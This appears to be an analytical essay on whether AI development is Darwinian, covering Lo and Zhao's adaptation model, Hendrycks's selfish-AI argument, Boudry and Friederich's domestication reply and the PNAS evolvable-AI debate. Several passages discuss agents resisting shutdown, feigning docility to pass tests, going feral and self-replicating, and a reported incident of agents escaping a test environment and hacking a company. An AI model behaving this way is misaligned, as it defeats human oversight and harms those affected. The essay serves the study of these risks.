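Lo and Zhao (2026), in the MIT working paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a simple model to work out how much faster a population adapts if its members pass on their improvements. In each generation, every individual chooses action a or action b. The environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and the state determines which action succeeds. Individuals who chose that action leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. Let p be the probability that a succeeds, and let f be the share of a lineage that chooses a. If the whole lineage always chose a, it would die out the first time b was right, so it does better when some members choose each action. Its long-run growth is highest when f equals p.

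A lineage with any other f grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the lost growth its regret:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Log is the natural logarithm. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, regret is about 0.081, so the lineage loses roughly 8 per cent of its growth in every generation. When f is close to p, regret is proportional to the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

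In their main example, p shifts permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. A tiny adapted lineage, one individual in 10,000, already has f = 0.6 and keeps it. Everyone else belongs to a maladapted lineage that starts at f = 0.4. Write q for the adapted lineage's share of the population and f for the maladapted lineage's current behaviour. The population's regret depends only on its average behaviour, which falls short of the optimum by

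(1 − q) × (0.6 − f)

Selection can shrink this gap by raising q, and learning or redesign can shrink it by raising f. The Price equation makes nearly the same division between shares and traits.

Selection between the two lineages operates in all three versions of the model. In the Darwinian version, f never changes, so all adaptation comes from selection. In the Lamarckian version, the maladapted lineage also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation, where λ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they pass it on. After t generations, a fraction (1 − λ)ᵗ of the gap remains. In the agent-directed version, the lineage first generates n variants, each of which closes a random fraction, between zero and a maximum ρ, of the gap. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, which then learns as in the Lamarckian version.

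Lo and Zhao prove how quickly regret shrinks in the long run, and they call this speed the adaptation rate. At a rate of κ, regret is eventually multiplied by e^(−κ) each generation.

| Version | Adaptation rate | Rate in the example | Fall in regret per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% |
| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 56% |

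Δ, here 0.081, is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment and therefore the adapted lineage's growth advantage. G is the average gain from search, measured as the fall in the logarithm of the gap. It equals the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. The example uses λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and a single variant (n = 1), which gives G ≈ 0.31. The factors of two appear because regret depends on the square of the gap.

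More variants always raise G, but each adds less than the one before. If ρ = 1, so that a variant may come arbitrarily close to the optimum, G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and grows without limit. If ρ = 0.5, G cannot exceed 0.69. An agent trying to reach a target with the fewest resources should therefore limit the number of variants. If learning uses one unit of resources per generation and each variant uses 0.05, the best number is nine when ρ = 1, five when ρ = 0.5, and none when ρ = 0.005.

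### Rarity and the ranking

The adaptation rate leaves out an initial delay, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. The adapted lineage grows about 8 per cent faster per generation than the other lineage, so from a share of one in 10,000 it needs about log(10,000)/Δ ≈ 114 generations to become as common. The population's average behaviour barely changes until the adapted lineage is fairly common. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations, and if no agent starts with the good design, the Darwinian population never adapts.

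In the other two versions the majority improves itself instead of waiting for a minority to replace it, so the delay has a fixed limit however rare the good design is. With λ = 0.1, learning alone reduces the gap to a tenth, and regret to about a hundredth, in 22 generations, even if q is zero. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories and report the average number of generations needed:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
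|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection has much less effect in the Lamarckian version than in the Darwinian one, because the adapted lineage loses its advantage as the majority learns. At the average growth rates, its share would rise only from 0.010 to about 0.015 per cent before the two lineages behave almost identically. Nearly all the agents end up with the good behaviour while still belonging to the lineage that began with the wrong one.

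Learning does not always speed things up, however. Comparing the two formulas, −2 log(1 − λ) is larger than 2Δ only if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

which is about 0.078 in the example. When this holds, Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution has the highest long-run rate, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution. For sufficiently strict targets, their expected times follow the same order.

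With λ = 0.01, the condition fails, and the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to cut its regret to 1 per cent, compared with 145 for the population that cannot learn. Slow learning holds the population back because the majority, which has a worse design, inherits improvements that are enough to keep it from being replaced but too small to make it good quickly. The adapted lineage's share would level off at about 0.6 per cent, again assuming average growth rates.

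The condition concerns long-run rates, but the rarity of the adapted lineage can matter more over shorter periods. With λ = 0.05, which is also below the threshold, learning alone would cut regret to 1 per cent in about 45 generations, before selection had made the adapted lineage common.

### Assumptions behind the ranking

The agent-directed result relies heavily on the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction, though by a varying distance. Suppose instead that half of them moved the same random distance the wrong way. With only one variant per generation, the evaluator would have no alternatives to choose from, and search would add about 0.09 to the adaptation rate instead of 0.61. Reducing regret to 1 per cent would take roughly 16 generations instead of 6.2. If more than about 59 per cent of variants went the wrong way, search would on average widen the gap, and learning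 would have to make up the loss.

Generating several variants would reduce this problem, provided the evaluator discards the bad ones. Lo and Zhao's evaluator always identifies the variant closest to the true optimum, and the learning step then moves towards the same point. The agent does not need to know where the optimum is, because the model's rules supply the right direction at every stage. Extra variants would help less if the evaluator sometimes misjudged them, and Lo and Zhao prove in a separate theorem that an evaluator with the wrong target would lead the lineage to the wrong behaviour.

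They also leave out mutation, which puts the Darwinian version at a disadvantage when the good design is absent or extremely rare. If one birth in a million produced the design by accident, a very large population would nearly always contain a few individuals with it. Starting from one in a million, the adapted lineage would need about 170 generations to catch up, so the delay would no longer be unlimited. Mutation would also spoil some copies of the good design, so the Darwinian population would always have a little regret.

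Learning and searching do not themselves reduce an individual's number of offspring in this model. Lo and Zhao include a penalty for generating variants when they work out how many an agent should generate, but the number of offspring depends only on whether the individual chose the right action. In Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation, learning used resources that agents needed for copying, and when it used enough of them, the agents that never learned did better. Lo and Zhao also assume that everyone in the maladapted lineage improves at the same speed. If some members learned faster or used fewer resources to search, they could leave more descendants, and selection would start to favor their way of improving.

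## Whether foresight makes evolution less Darwinian

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection operates between lineages whether or not their members can plan, and planning changes how quickly the population adapts. The model does not cover what kind of agent results. Selection produced both wolves and spaniels, the latter because people chose which dogs could breed. We therefore cannot tell whether AI systems will be aggressive or docile just from knowing that selection will act on them.

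### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary, because an army, a company and a person who wants an assistant need different agents. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt existing models, reuse their designs and training data, and let new systems learn from old ones. Some will spread further than others, because customers prefer cheaper or more accurate agents and competitors imitate whatever sells. If these conditions hold, selection will occur whatever anyone intends.

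Hendrycks thinks the strength of selection will depend on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are, and how intensely companies and countries compete. He finds it plausible that all three will be high. How far evolution goes depends on the number of generations, and a generation of AI might last minutes.

He then argues that selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear. Among AI agents, Hendrycks compares one whose instructions forbid breaking the law with another whose instructions only forbid getting caught. The less constrained agent has more options, so it will sometimes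 do better and never has to do worse. Likewise, an agent entangled in its owner's business will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off.

Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals help each other apply between AI and humans. An animal may help another that can return the favour, but a far more capable AI would gain little from human favours. Animals also help their relatives. Biologists summarise the condition for this as rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the sacrifice by the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. Humans and AI systems are hardly related, so r is close to zero, while copies of one AI are almost identical. Hendrycks therefore expects selection for helping relatives to make AI systems favour each other over people.

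Finally, he argues that competition will weaken human control. A company that checks every decision its agents make will fall behind one that does not. He sees a similar trend in the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later programs learned their own strategies, which made them stronger and more versatile but much harder to inspect.

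Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions is hard to dispute because the conditions require so little. Most disagreement is about whether selection will favour selfishness when people or the agents themselves do the choosing.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but object that many different processes do, and that only some of these tend to produce selfish creatures. To distinguish between them, they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places each evolving population in a space with several dimensions, rather than simply classing it as Darwinian or non-Darwinian. Clear cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one region of this space, and marginal cases lie further away.

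One dimension is the fidelity of inheritance, or how reliably offspring resemble their parents. If the resemblance is too weak, an advantage disappears before it can spread, but if copying is perfect, no new variants arise. When cells copy DNA, they initially get about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair reduce this to one in ten billion or fewer in organisms such as animals and plants. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses a marginal case because, although some spread more than others, they have no source of variation.

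Another dimension is continuity, or how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes. Selection can improve a design step by step when small changes have small effects. If almost any change is ruinous, blind variation has no gradual route to a better design, as in Hinton and Nowlan's example of the brain that works only if all twenty connections are correct. An agent that can predict which distant design will work can build it directly, without intermediate steps.

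Godfrey-Smith also considers how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits. If lightning kills one of two identical trees, the survivor leaves more seedlings, but none of its own traits explain why. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft's monopoly kept in use by making it necessary for some websites and preventing people from removing it. People stopped using it as it became slow and incompatible with new websites, so its own features eventually mattered.

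Boudry and Friederich also consider how much individuals inherit from others besides their parents, and how much foresight guides the process. They regard foresight as the most important difference between AI and typical Darwinian evolution. The table gives approximate positions for four cases:

| | Bacterium | Dog breed | Company's model line | Self-editing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to parents | Very close | Close, though puppies mix two parents' genes | Variable, since a new version may have a new design and training data | Exact in the files it leaves alone, perhaps slight in those it rewrites |
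| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Usually small | Often small, but developers also replace whole designs | Unpredictable, since one wrong line can break the agent |
| Dependence of success on intrinsic traits | Mostly high | High, but the breeder decides which traits count | Partial, since marketing and existing customers matter | Partial, since its owner's budget and the price of computing matter |
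| Inheritance from non-parents | Some, when bacteria exchange genes | Little | Extensive | Extensive if agents share files |
| Foresight | None | In choosing which dogs breed | In designing versions and choosing which to release | In designing successors and choosing among drafts |

The bacterium is the clearest Darwinian case in the table, although it can acquire genes from its neighbours. The company's model line and the self-editing agent are less Darwinian on most dimensions. Boudry and Friederich write that when developers share improvements freely and replace whole designs, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

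However, some parts of a self-editing agent may evolve in a more Darwinian way than others. Suppose an agent rewrites its tools in every generation but never changes the rule for when to start another copy. Its tools change too much for selection among lineages to improve them gradually, but the copying rule is inherited unchanged, so selection can act on it as reliably as on a bacterial gene. An average over all the agent's files would hide this difference.

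Selection can be strong even in a population far from the Darwinian region. The distance means that selection probably did not produce the agents' designs through many small improvements, but it can still determine which of several finished designs becomes common, however their makers arrived at them.

### The domestication argument

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that current AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, copy and release, rather than leaving this to competition in the wild.

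Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection will act on AI, but the evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least prevent them from breeding.

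The word "selfish" is similarly ambiguous. Biologists sometimes describe genes as selfish because genes that cause more copies of themselves to exist become more common. In this sense, the genes for a cocker spaniel's floppy ears are selfish, since people find the ears cute and breed more spaniels, but the spaniel isn't thereby selfish towards its owner. Boudry and Friederich think this usage adds little when a person is doing the choosing. Hendrycks's definition lies between the two meanings, because it covers behaviour that often harms others but does not require a selfish motive. He counts an AI as selfish if it leaves people jobless by automating their work, but its owner may have selected it for that behaviour.

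Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding in an appendix, where he writes that people who appear to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a company has to release its most profitable agent or go bankrupt, he sees little point in distinguishing the company's choice from natural selection. On this view, natural selection already drives nearly all industrial AI development.

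Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous and regulators enforce standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competing suppliers would cut corners. These cases show that market competition need not favour dangerous designs, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A plane crash is easy to notice and investigators can usually find its cause, while a subtly manipulative agent may leave no such obvious evidence.

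A small model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, docile and pushy. Pushy agents complete more tasks, so customers make 1.2 copies of each for every copy of a docile agent. Before each round of copying, developers test all the agents and delete a fraction d of the pushy ones, without deleting any docile ones by mistake. The relative fitness of pushy agents, compared with docile ones, is then

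1.2 × (1 − d)

Docile agents spread if developers catch more than about 17 per cent of pushy agents each round. Starting from equal numbers, after twenty rounds pushy agents make up about 3 per cent of the population if developers catch 30 per cent of them each round, and about 82 per cent if they catch only 10 per cent. If pushiness became more useful and customers made 1.5 copies of each pushy agent, catching 30 per cent would no longer be enough for docile agents to spread.

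Boudry and Friederich are right that foresighted choosers can favour docility, and the choosers do not need perfect tests to do so. But Hendrycks is right that having choosers does not guarantee docility, because the result depends on how much competition rewards the unwanted trait and how often developers detect it. Every significant developer also has to test its agents. If 1 per cent of agents are pushy and belong to a company that deletes none, they will outnumber the docile agents after 26 rounds at the original advantage of 20 per cent.

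The model does not account for deception. A pushy agent that understands how developers choose might act docile during tests. Boudry and Friederich respond that such an agent must already be selfish to have a reason to deceive, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. They add that deception would count as a Darwinian process only if it grew over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their response answers the claim that selection alone would turn docile agents into deceivers, but it does not help a developer much if training has already produced some, since tests that a deceptive agent can pass would not remove it.

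Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems that are good at killing. Boudry and Friederich also admit that engineers understand modern AI systems less well than aircraft or reactors. They compare today's developers to farmers who bred crops without knowing any genetics and sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes. But they see no reason to expect selection by people to produce an instinct for dominance by default.

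### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision. They call this "going feral", the term for domesticated animals that escape human control and breed on their own. Agents that competed for computing time and money over many generations, with some variation between copies, might come to resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out that this could happen, either accidentally or deliberately.

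In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper about this danger in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Humans set the standard of success and control reproduction in breeder scenarios, while selection arises from an open environment in ecosystem scenarios. This distinction is similar to the one between domesticated and feral AI.

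Boudry discusses many of the paper's examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Engineers have used genetic algorithms since the 1960s, and AI developers now apply the same approach to prompts and whole models. These are breeder scenarios, because people choose the tests. Tierra, a closed simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of the parasites, though nobody had selected for either.

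Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some recent AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and automatic tests score the results. The agents that succeed also become better at rewriting agents, so an improvement can speed up later ones. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents may reproduce. He is right that people control reproduction, but choosing the test does not by itself give them control over everything that changes, because a test of coding skill does not directly limit traits that do not affect the score.

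The PNAS paper also challenges the comparison with farm animals. Breeders usually selected for traits such as milk yield or corn cob size, which had little effect on people's ability to control the animal or plant. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. Successful selection could therefore remove the developers' advantage over AI. The NESS (2026), discussing the paper, notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

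Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have outplayed every human for years without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that a narrow skill can grow without such a drive. It is less informative about agents that can write software, use credentials and start other programs, the skills an agent would need to copy itself. In the model of docile and pushy agents, greater ability could also reduce d by helping pushy agents pass tests, even if it created no new desire.

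Müller, Steels and Szathmáry further object that nobody has central control over AI development. Anyone can download an openly available model, change it and share the result. A company may select for docility, while people who later modify its model select for compulsive use, evasion of filters or skill at attacking computers. Boudry argues that this still isn't blind selection. Thousands of farmers and dog owners independently bred crops and dogs in many directions because they wanted different things. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will end up selfish.

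Variety among breeders helps if their preferences differ. If half of customers want a chatty agent and half want a terse one, neither type has to take over. But nearly all of them may want agents that are cheap and finish the job, and selection for those shared preferences would add up across the market. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a definite goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. A market with many buyers may be closer to unconscious selection, because each buyer thinks ahead about a purchase but perhaps nobody thinks ahead about the population.

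Boudry responded for a general audience in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in May 2026, and published a shorter commentary in PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) emphasised that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to test for. A design that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks on average has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks, and developers would need about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. If the design also does ordinary work better than its rivals, even a careful breeder will choose it.

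In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that such opacity is risky but points out that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour. The comparison misses part of the problem, because a badly bred dog can do only limited damage before someone notices, while an operator may run thousands of copies of an AI at once.

Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it gives AI systems influence over people, which could help those systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense, because deceiving does not make a model more common. He thinks they merely reproduce patterns from human writing. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler's view that developers select parameters, designs and training methods, and that whole AI systems do not struggle to survive.

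That is probably true of most current systems, but there are exceptions in principle. Hendrycks points out that an agent that only appears useful may win customers. If its developer bases the next model on the version customers liked best, misleading them helps the design spread. Drexler's description would also not apply to an agent that passes its own files to its successor, because that agent is a whole system with descendants.

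Both sides agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. The PNAS paper likens efforts to control it to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of a rare variant that hides well, and all survivors then multiply at the same rate. Each clean-up makes the variant ten times as common relative to the rest. A variant that starts as one copy in a million makes up half the population after six clean-ups.

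Boudry expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Hackers have been writing new computer viruses for decades, and defenders have repeatedly adapted before the viruses could infect every machine. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But his main examples involve either natural evolution or viruses that people design, and he names an exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction. He thinks feral AI would differ because it would face capable domesticated AI as well as humans, which assumes that the domesticated systems stay ahead.

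The remaining disagreement is largely about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves, including those by Air and colleagues. They acknowledge that these abilities did not result from evolution, but think they could allow it to begin. Readers commenting on Boudry's essay raised a July 2026 incident in which agents based on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident showed that developers can control which models exist without controlling everything the models do. Domestication concerns only which models exist, and escaping from a test does not by itself found a population with inherited differences. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system has become evolvable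 enough to require special controls. Without them, people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it remains in the breeder scenario.

### The claim that planning makes selection irrelevant

Boudry and Friederich think that a sufficiently intelligent AI that escaped human control might plan its own evolution, deciding which features to develop, keep and remove. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to "a bumbling process" of unguided evolution. They point out that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of mammalian biomass, and that people increasingly control how livestock evolve. If human intelligence has reduced the role of blind selection in this way, greater intelligence might reduce it further.

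Boudry and Friederich present this as speculation, and they do not claim that Lewontin's conditions would cease to hold. A stronger version of the idea would be that planning makes selection irrelevant:

1. Agents can test designs before building them, so bad variants rarely enter the population.
2. Agents can redesign their successors faster than one lineage can replace another, so selection has little time to act.
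3. The agents' choices therefore explain which designs exist, and differences in reproduction explain almost nothing.

Testing before building makes variation less wasteful, because an agent can discard a bad draft while a bacterium has to live with a harmful mutation. But a test removes only what the tester recognises as bad, and drafts that all pass a test for clean code may still differ in fitness. Prediction also has limits, and even aircraft engineers, who understand aerodynamics, learn partly by trial and error. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that evolutionary search often finds better solutions than deliberate design when a problem has too many combinations to analyse.

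The claim about speed is better supported. In Lo and Zhao's main example, agents that searched for better variants adapted long before the better lineage could have replaced them. But the whole majority improves together in that model, and in the Price equation example, redesign by only some of the agents soon stopped mattering.

Fast redesign can even increase the variation that selection acts on. Suppose that every agent in a population leaves 1.25 successors. With no differences in fitness, selection cannot change the average. If the agents redesign themselves independently, and half of them now leave 1.0 successors while the others leave 1.5, the average is still 1.25. But the variance in fitness is now 0.0625, and by the simple version of Fisher's theorem selection raises average fitness by 0.05 in the next round. Redesign leaves selection with little effect only if it makes agents more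 alike, for example because they all adopt the same improvement. The sharing that Boudry and Friederich describe therefore matters at least as much as planning, since agents that copy each other can become uniform without planning, while agents that plan separately may become more varied.

The conclusion about explanation confuses why a design has its features with why that design is common. Suppose a thousand companies each carefully design an agent, and 990 of them go bankrupt. The surviving companies' decisions explain what their agents are like, but the bankruptcies explain why customers see those agents and not the others. Breeders' choices explain why dairy cows produce so much milk, but explaining why high-yielding cows are now so common also requires knowing how many calves people raised from each kind of cow. If agents pass on their aims and their standards for judging designs, these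 can also affect how many successors the agents leave, so selection can act on the aims and standards too.

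## Selection among ways of redesigning oneself

An agent inherits a redesign policy, a way of changing itself that includes its aims and standards. The policy covers what the agent tries to improve, how many drafts it tests, how much computing it uses for the search and what it refuses to change. If two agents do their work equally well but follow different policies and pass them to their successors, their lineages will improve at different speeds. The policy of the lineage that grows faster will become common, even if no agent compares the two policies.

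Biologists call this second-order selection. It favours a trait because the trait leads to better variants among its bearers' descendants, whether or not the bearers leave more offspring. For redesign policies to be selected this way, Lewontin's conditions require that they differ, pass to successors and affect how well later designs reproduce. Agents could escape this selection by rewriting their policies so freely that a successor's policy no longer resembled its parent's.

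### A lineage that improves against one that does not

Suppose two lineages start with the same design, which can leave 1.2 successors per generation. Members of the fixed lineage only copy themselves. Members of the improving lineage spend a sixth of their resources on designing and testing successors, so at first they leave only 1.0 successors each, but every successor is 10 per cent fitter than its parent. Each lineage starts with a size of 1:

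| Generations | Size of fixed lineage | Size of improving lineage | Successors per improving agent in the latest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.59 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 72.9 | 2.36 |

The improving agents are fitter than the fixed ones from the third generation, but their lineage is still smaller after the fourth because it has to make up for its slow start. If the fixed lineage begins F times as fit and the improving lineage gains a fraction r per generation, the improving lineage overtakes after

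1 + 2 log F / log(1 + r)

generations. That is 4.8 in this example. With gains of 1 per cent instead of 10, it would be about 38.

Every edit here is deliberate and succeeds, but growth and the length of the competition, rather than the agents' planning, determine which policy becomes common. An operator who closed down the smaller lineage after four generations would remove the better policy.

The result also depends on how much improvement is still possible. Suppose the improving agents reach a fitness of 1.95 after seven improvements and can find nothing better, but still use a sixth of their resources to search. An offshoot that stopped searching would leave 1.2 times as many successors, giving it a fitness of about 2.34, and would replace the agents that kept searching.

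### Mutation rates in bacteria

Bacteria cannot plan, but they inherit a mutation rate, which depends partly on their genes for copying and repairing DNA. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has followed twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor for more than 73,000 generations. According to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*, six of the twelve had evolved into hypermutators by generation 50,000, typically because a broken repair gene had raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold.

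Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so a hypermutator has a disadvantage, but a small one. The ancestor makes only about one mutation per 2,000 divisions. Even at a hundred times that rate, about 95 per cent of offspring have no new mutation, and the LTEE researchers estimate the loss of fitness at about 1 per cent. Selection removes hypermutators, but new ones keep appearing as cells lose repair genes, so by these figures they should make up between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of a population.

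Each hypermutator, however, is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next mutation good enough to sweep through the population. If hypermutators make up 0.05 per cent of the cells, they have about a 5 per cent chance of producing it. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so the broken repair gene stays attached to the successful mutation and spreads with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. After 14 sweeps, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one began in a hypermutator. Once hypermutators reach 1 per cent of the population, they have an even chance of producing the next successful mutation, and they become very hard to displace.

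The advantage shrinks as the population runs out of large improvements. In one LTEE population, two separate lineages later cut the high mutation rate by about half, reducing the loss of fitness from about 1 to about 0.5 per cent. They still produced about fifty times as many beneficial mutations as they would have at the ancestral rate. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load* (2013), Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues relate this reduction to the theory that well-adapted populations in stable environments should keep mutation to a minimum. The advantage of the improving lineage in the example above also shrinks when its gains run out.

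Second-order selection can also act on which improvements remain possible. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived frozen bacteria from generation 500 of an LTEE population. Some belonged to the lineage that later took over, and others to lineages that died out. The eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers, and would have disappeared in about another 350 generations if that gap had stayed constant. To test whether the winners were just lucky, the researchers restarted evolution ten times from each of four strains, two of each kind. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1 per cent fitter than the losers', though not in every pairing.

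Four sequenced descendants of the winners had 16 new mutations between them and four descendants of the losers had 15, so a higher mutation rate does not explain the winners' success. The losers fell behind because an early mutation that helped them had made a later one useless. Mutations in the gene *spoT* appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 replayed populations and in none of the losers' 20. When the researchers inserted a *spoT* mutation, it gave a large benefit to a winning strain and no significant benefit to a losing one. An agent might deliberately make a change with a similar drawback, for example by merging its tools into one fast but tangled file that its successors cannot safely edit.

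Selection can make blind mutation look directed. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) grew bacteria that had to alternate between two forms, one that produces a cellulose mat and one that does not. Each of four populations contained eight lineages. A lineage that failed to evolve the required form in time died out, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place. In two populations, the successful lineages had damaged repair genes and mutated at least 300 times as fast throughout their DNA. A third population kept its ordinary overall mutation rate, but one gene acquired a repeated sequence that cells often lengthen or shorten by mistake, which switches the gene off and on. These mutations became about 10,000 times as frequent, and the share of lineages dying at each step fell from 26 to 10 per cent. The fourth population died out.

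The bacteria had no foresight, but their mutations became concentrated where earlier changes had been useful. This happened because the same two demands kept recurring and the experimenters made whole lineages compete. An agent that can reason about a new demand does not need such repetition, but it may still inherit habits of redesign that succeeded in past conditions.

These experiments do not show that selection usually tunes the rate of change to its best value. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered *E. coli* with four different mutation rates, let them evolve for 3,000 generations and concluded that too much mutation holds adaptation back. A high rate may also be a by-product of saving energy. *Interplay between Pleiotropy and Secondary Selection Determines Rise and Fall of Mutators in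 Stress Response* explains that some biologists think bacteria mutate more simply because accurate repair takes energy. Similarly, an agent that skips tests to save computing will make more erratic changes, and its policy may spread because of the savings rather than the changes.

Selection can also favour designs that tolerate bad changes. Harris, whose version of Fisher's theorem appeared earlier, works out a case with random mutation in an appendix to the same paper. Suppose fitness has a peak of height f₀ and falls away from it as a bell curve with variance s², in each of d traits. Mutation adds random changes with variance σ² to each trait. The long-run growth rate of a population on the peak is then

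f₀ × (s² / (s² + c))^(d/2), where c = (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²)) / 2

With two traits and σ² = 1, a narrow peak with a height of 1.5 and s² = 2 gives c = 2 and a growth rate of 0.75. A broad peak with a height of 1.2 and s² = 12 gives c = 4 and a growth rate of 0.90, so the population on the lower peak wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". Agents that sometimes misjudge their edits could face the same trade-off between a design that performs better but breaks easily and one that performs worse but tolerates mistakes.

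### Harris's tree of programs

The main part of Harris's paper drops random mutation. Its model starts with one program, which designs successors that design their own. The possible programs form a directed tree, in which every program after the first has one parent and no line of descent returns to an earlier point. Even a copy of a program is a new point in the tree, one generation later. In biology, by contrast, a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

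Two quantities govern the model. The design kernel, Qₘₙ, is the probability that program n produces program m as its successor, and it depends on the programs. Fitness, fₙ, depends on the humans, who allocate computing resources among the programs. If yₙ is the number of copies of program n, the number of copies of program m in the next generation is the sum, over all programs n, of

Qₘₙ × fₙ × yₙ

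Fitness and the design kernel are separate, so a program may receive a lot of computing power while designing bad successors. Experiments with coding agents suggest that agents that perform well may produce poor successors.

Harris measures a program's long-term prospects by its lineage exponent. Start with one copy of program n, and let Z(s) be the number of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is the value that

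Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. This is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. The fixed lineage in the example above has an exponent of 1.2. If the improving lineage stopped at a fitness of 1.95, its exponent would be 1.95, because the slow start only multiplies its size by a constant, and the effect of a constant on the average vanishes over many generations. An agent's current fitness therefore tells us little about its exponent.

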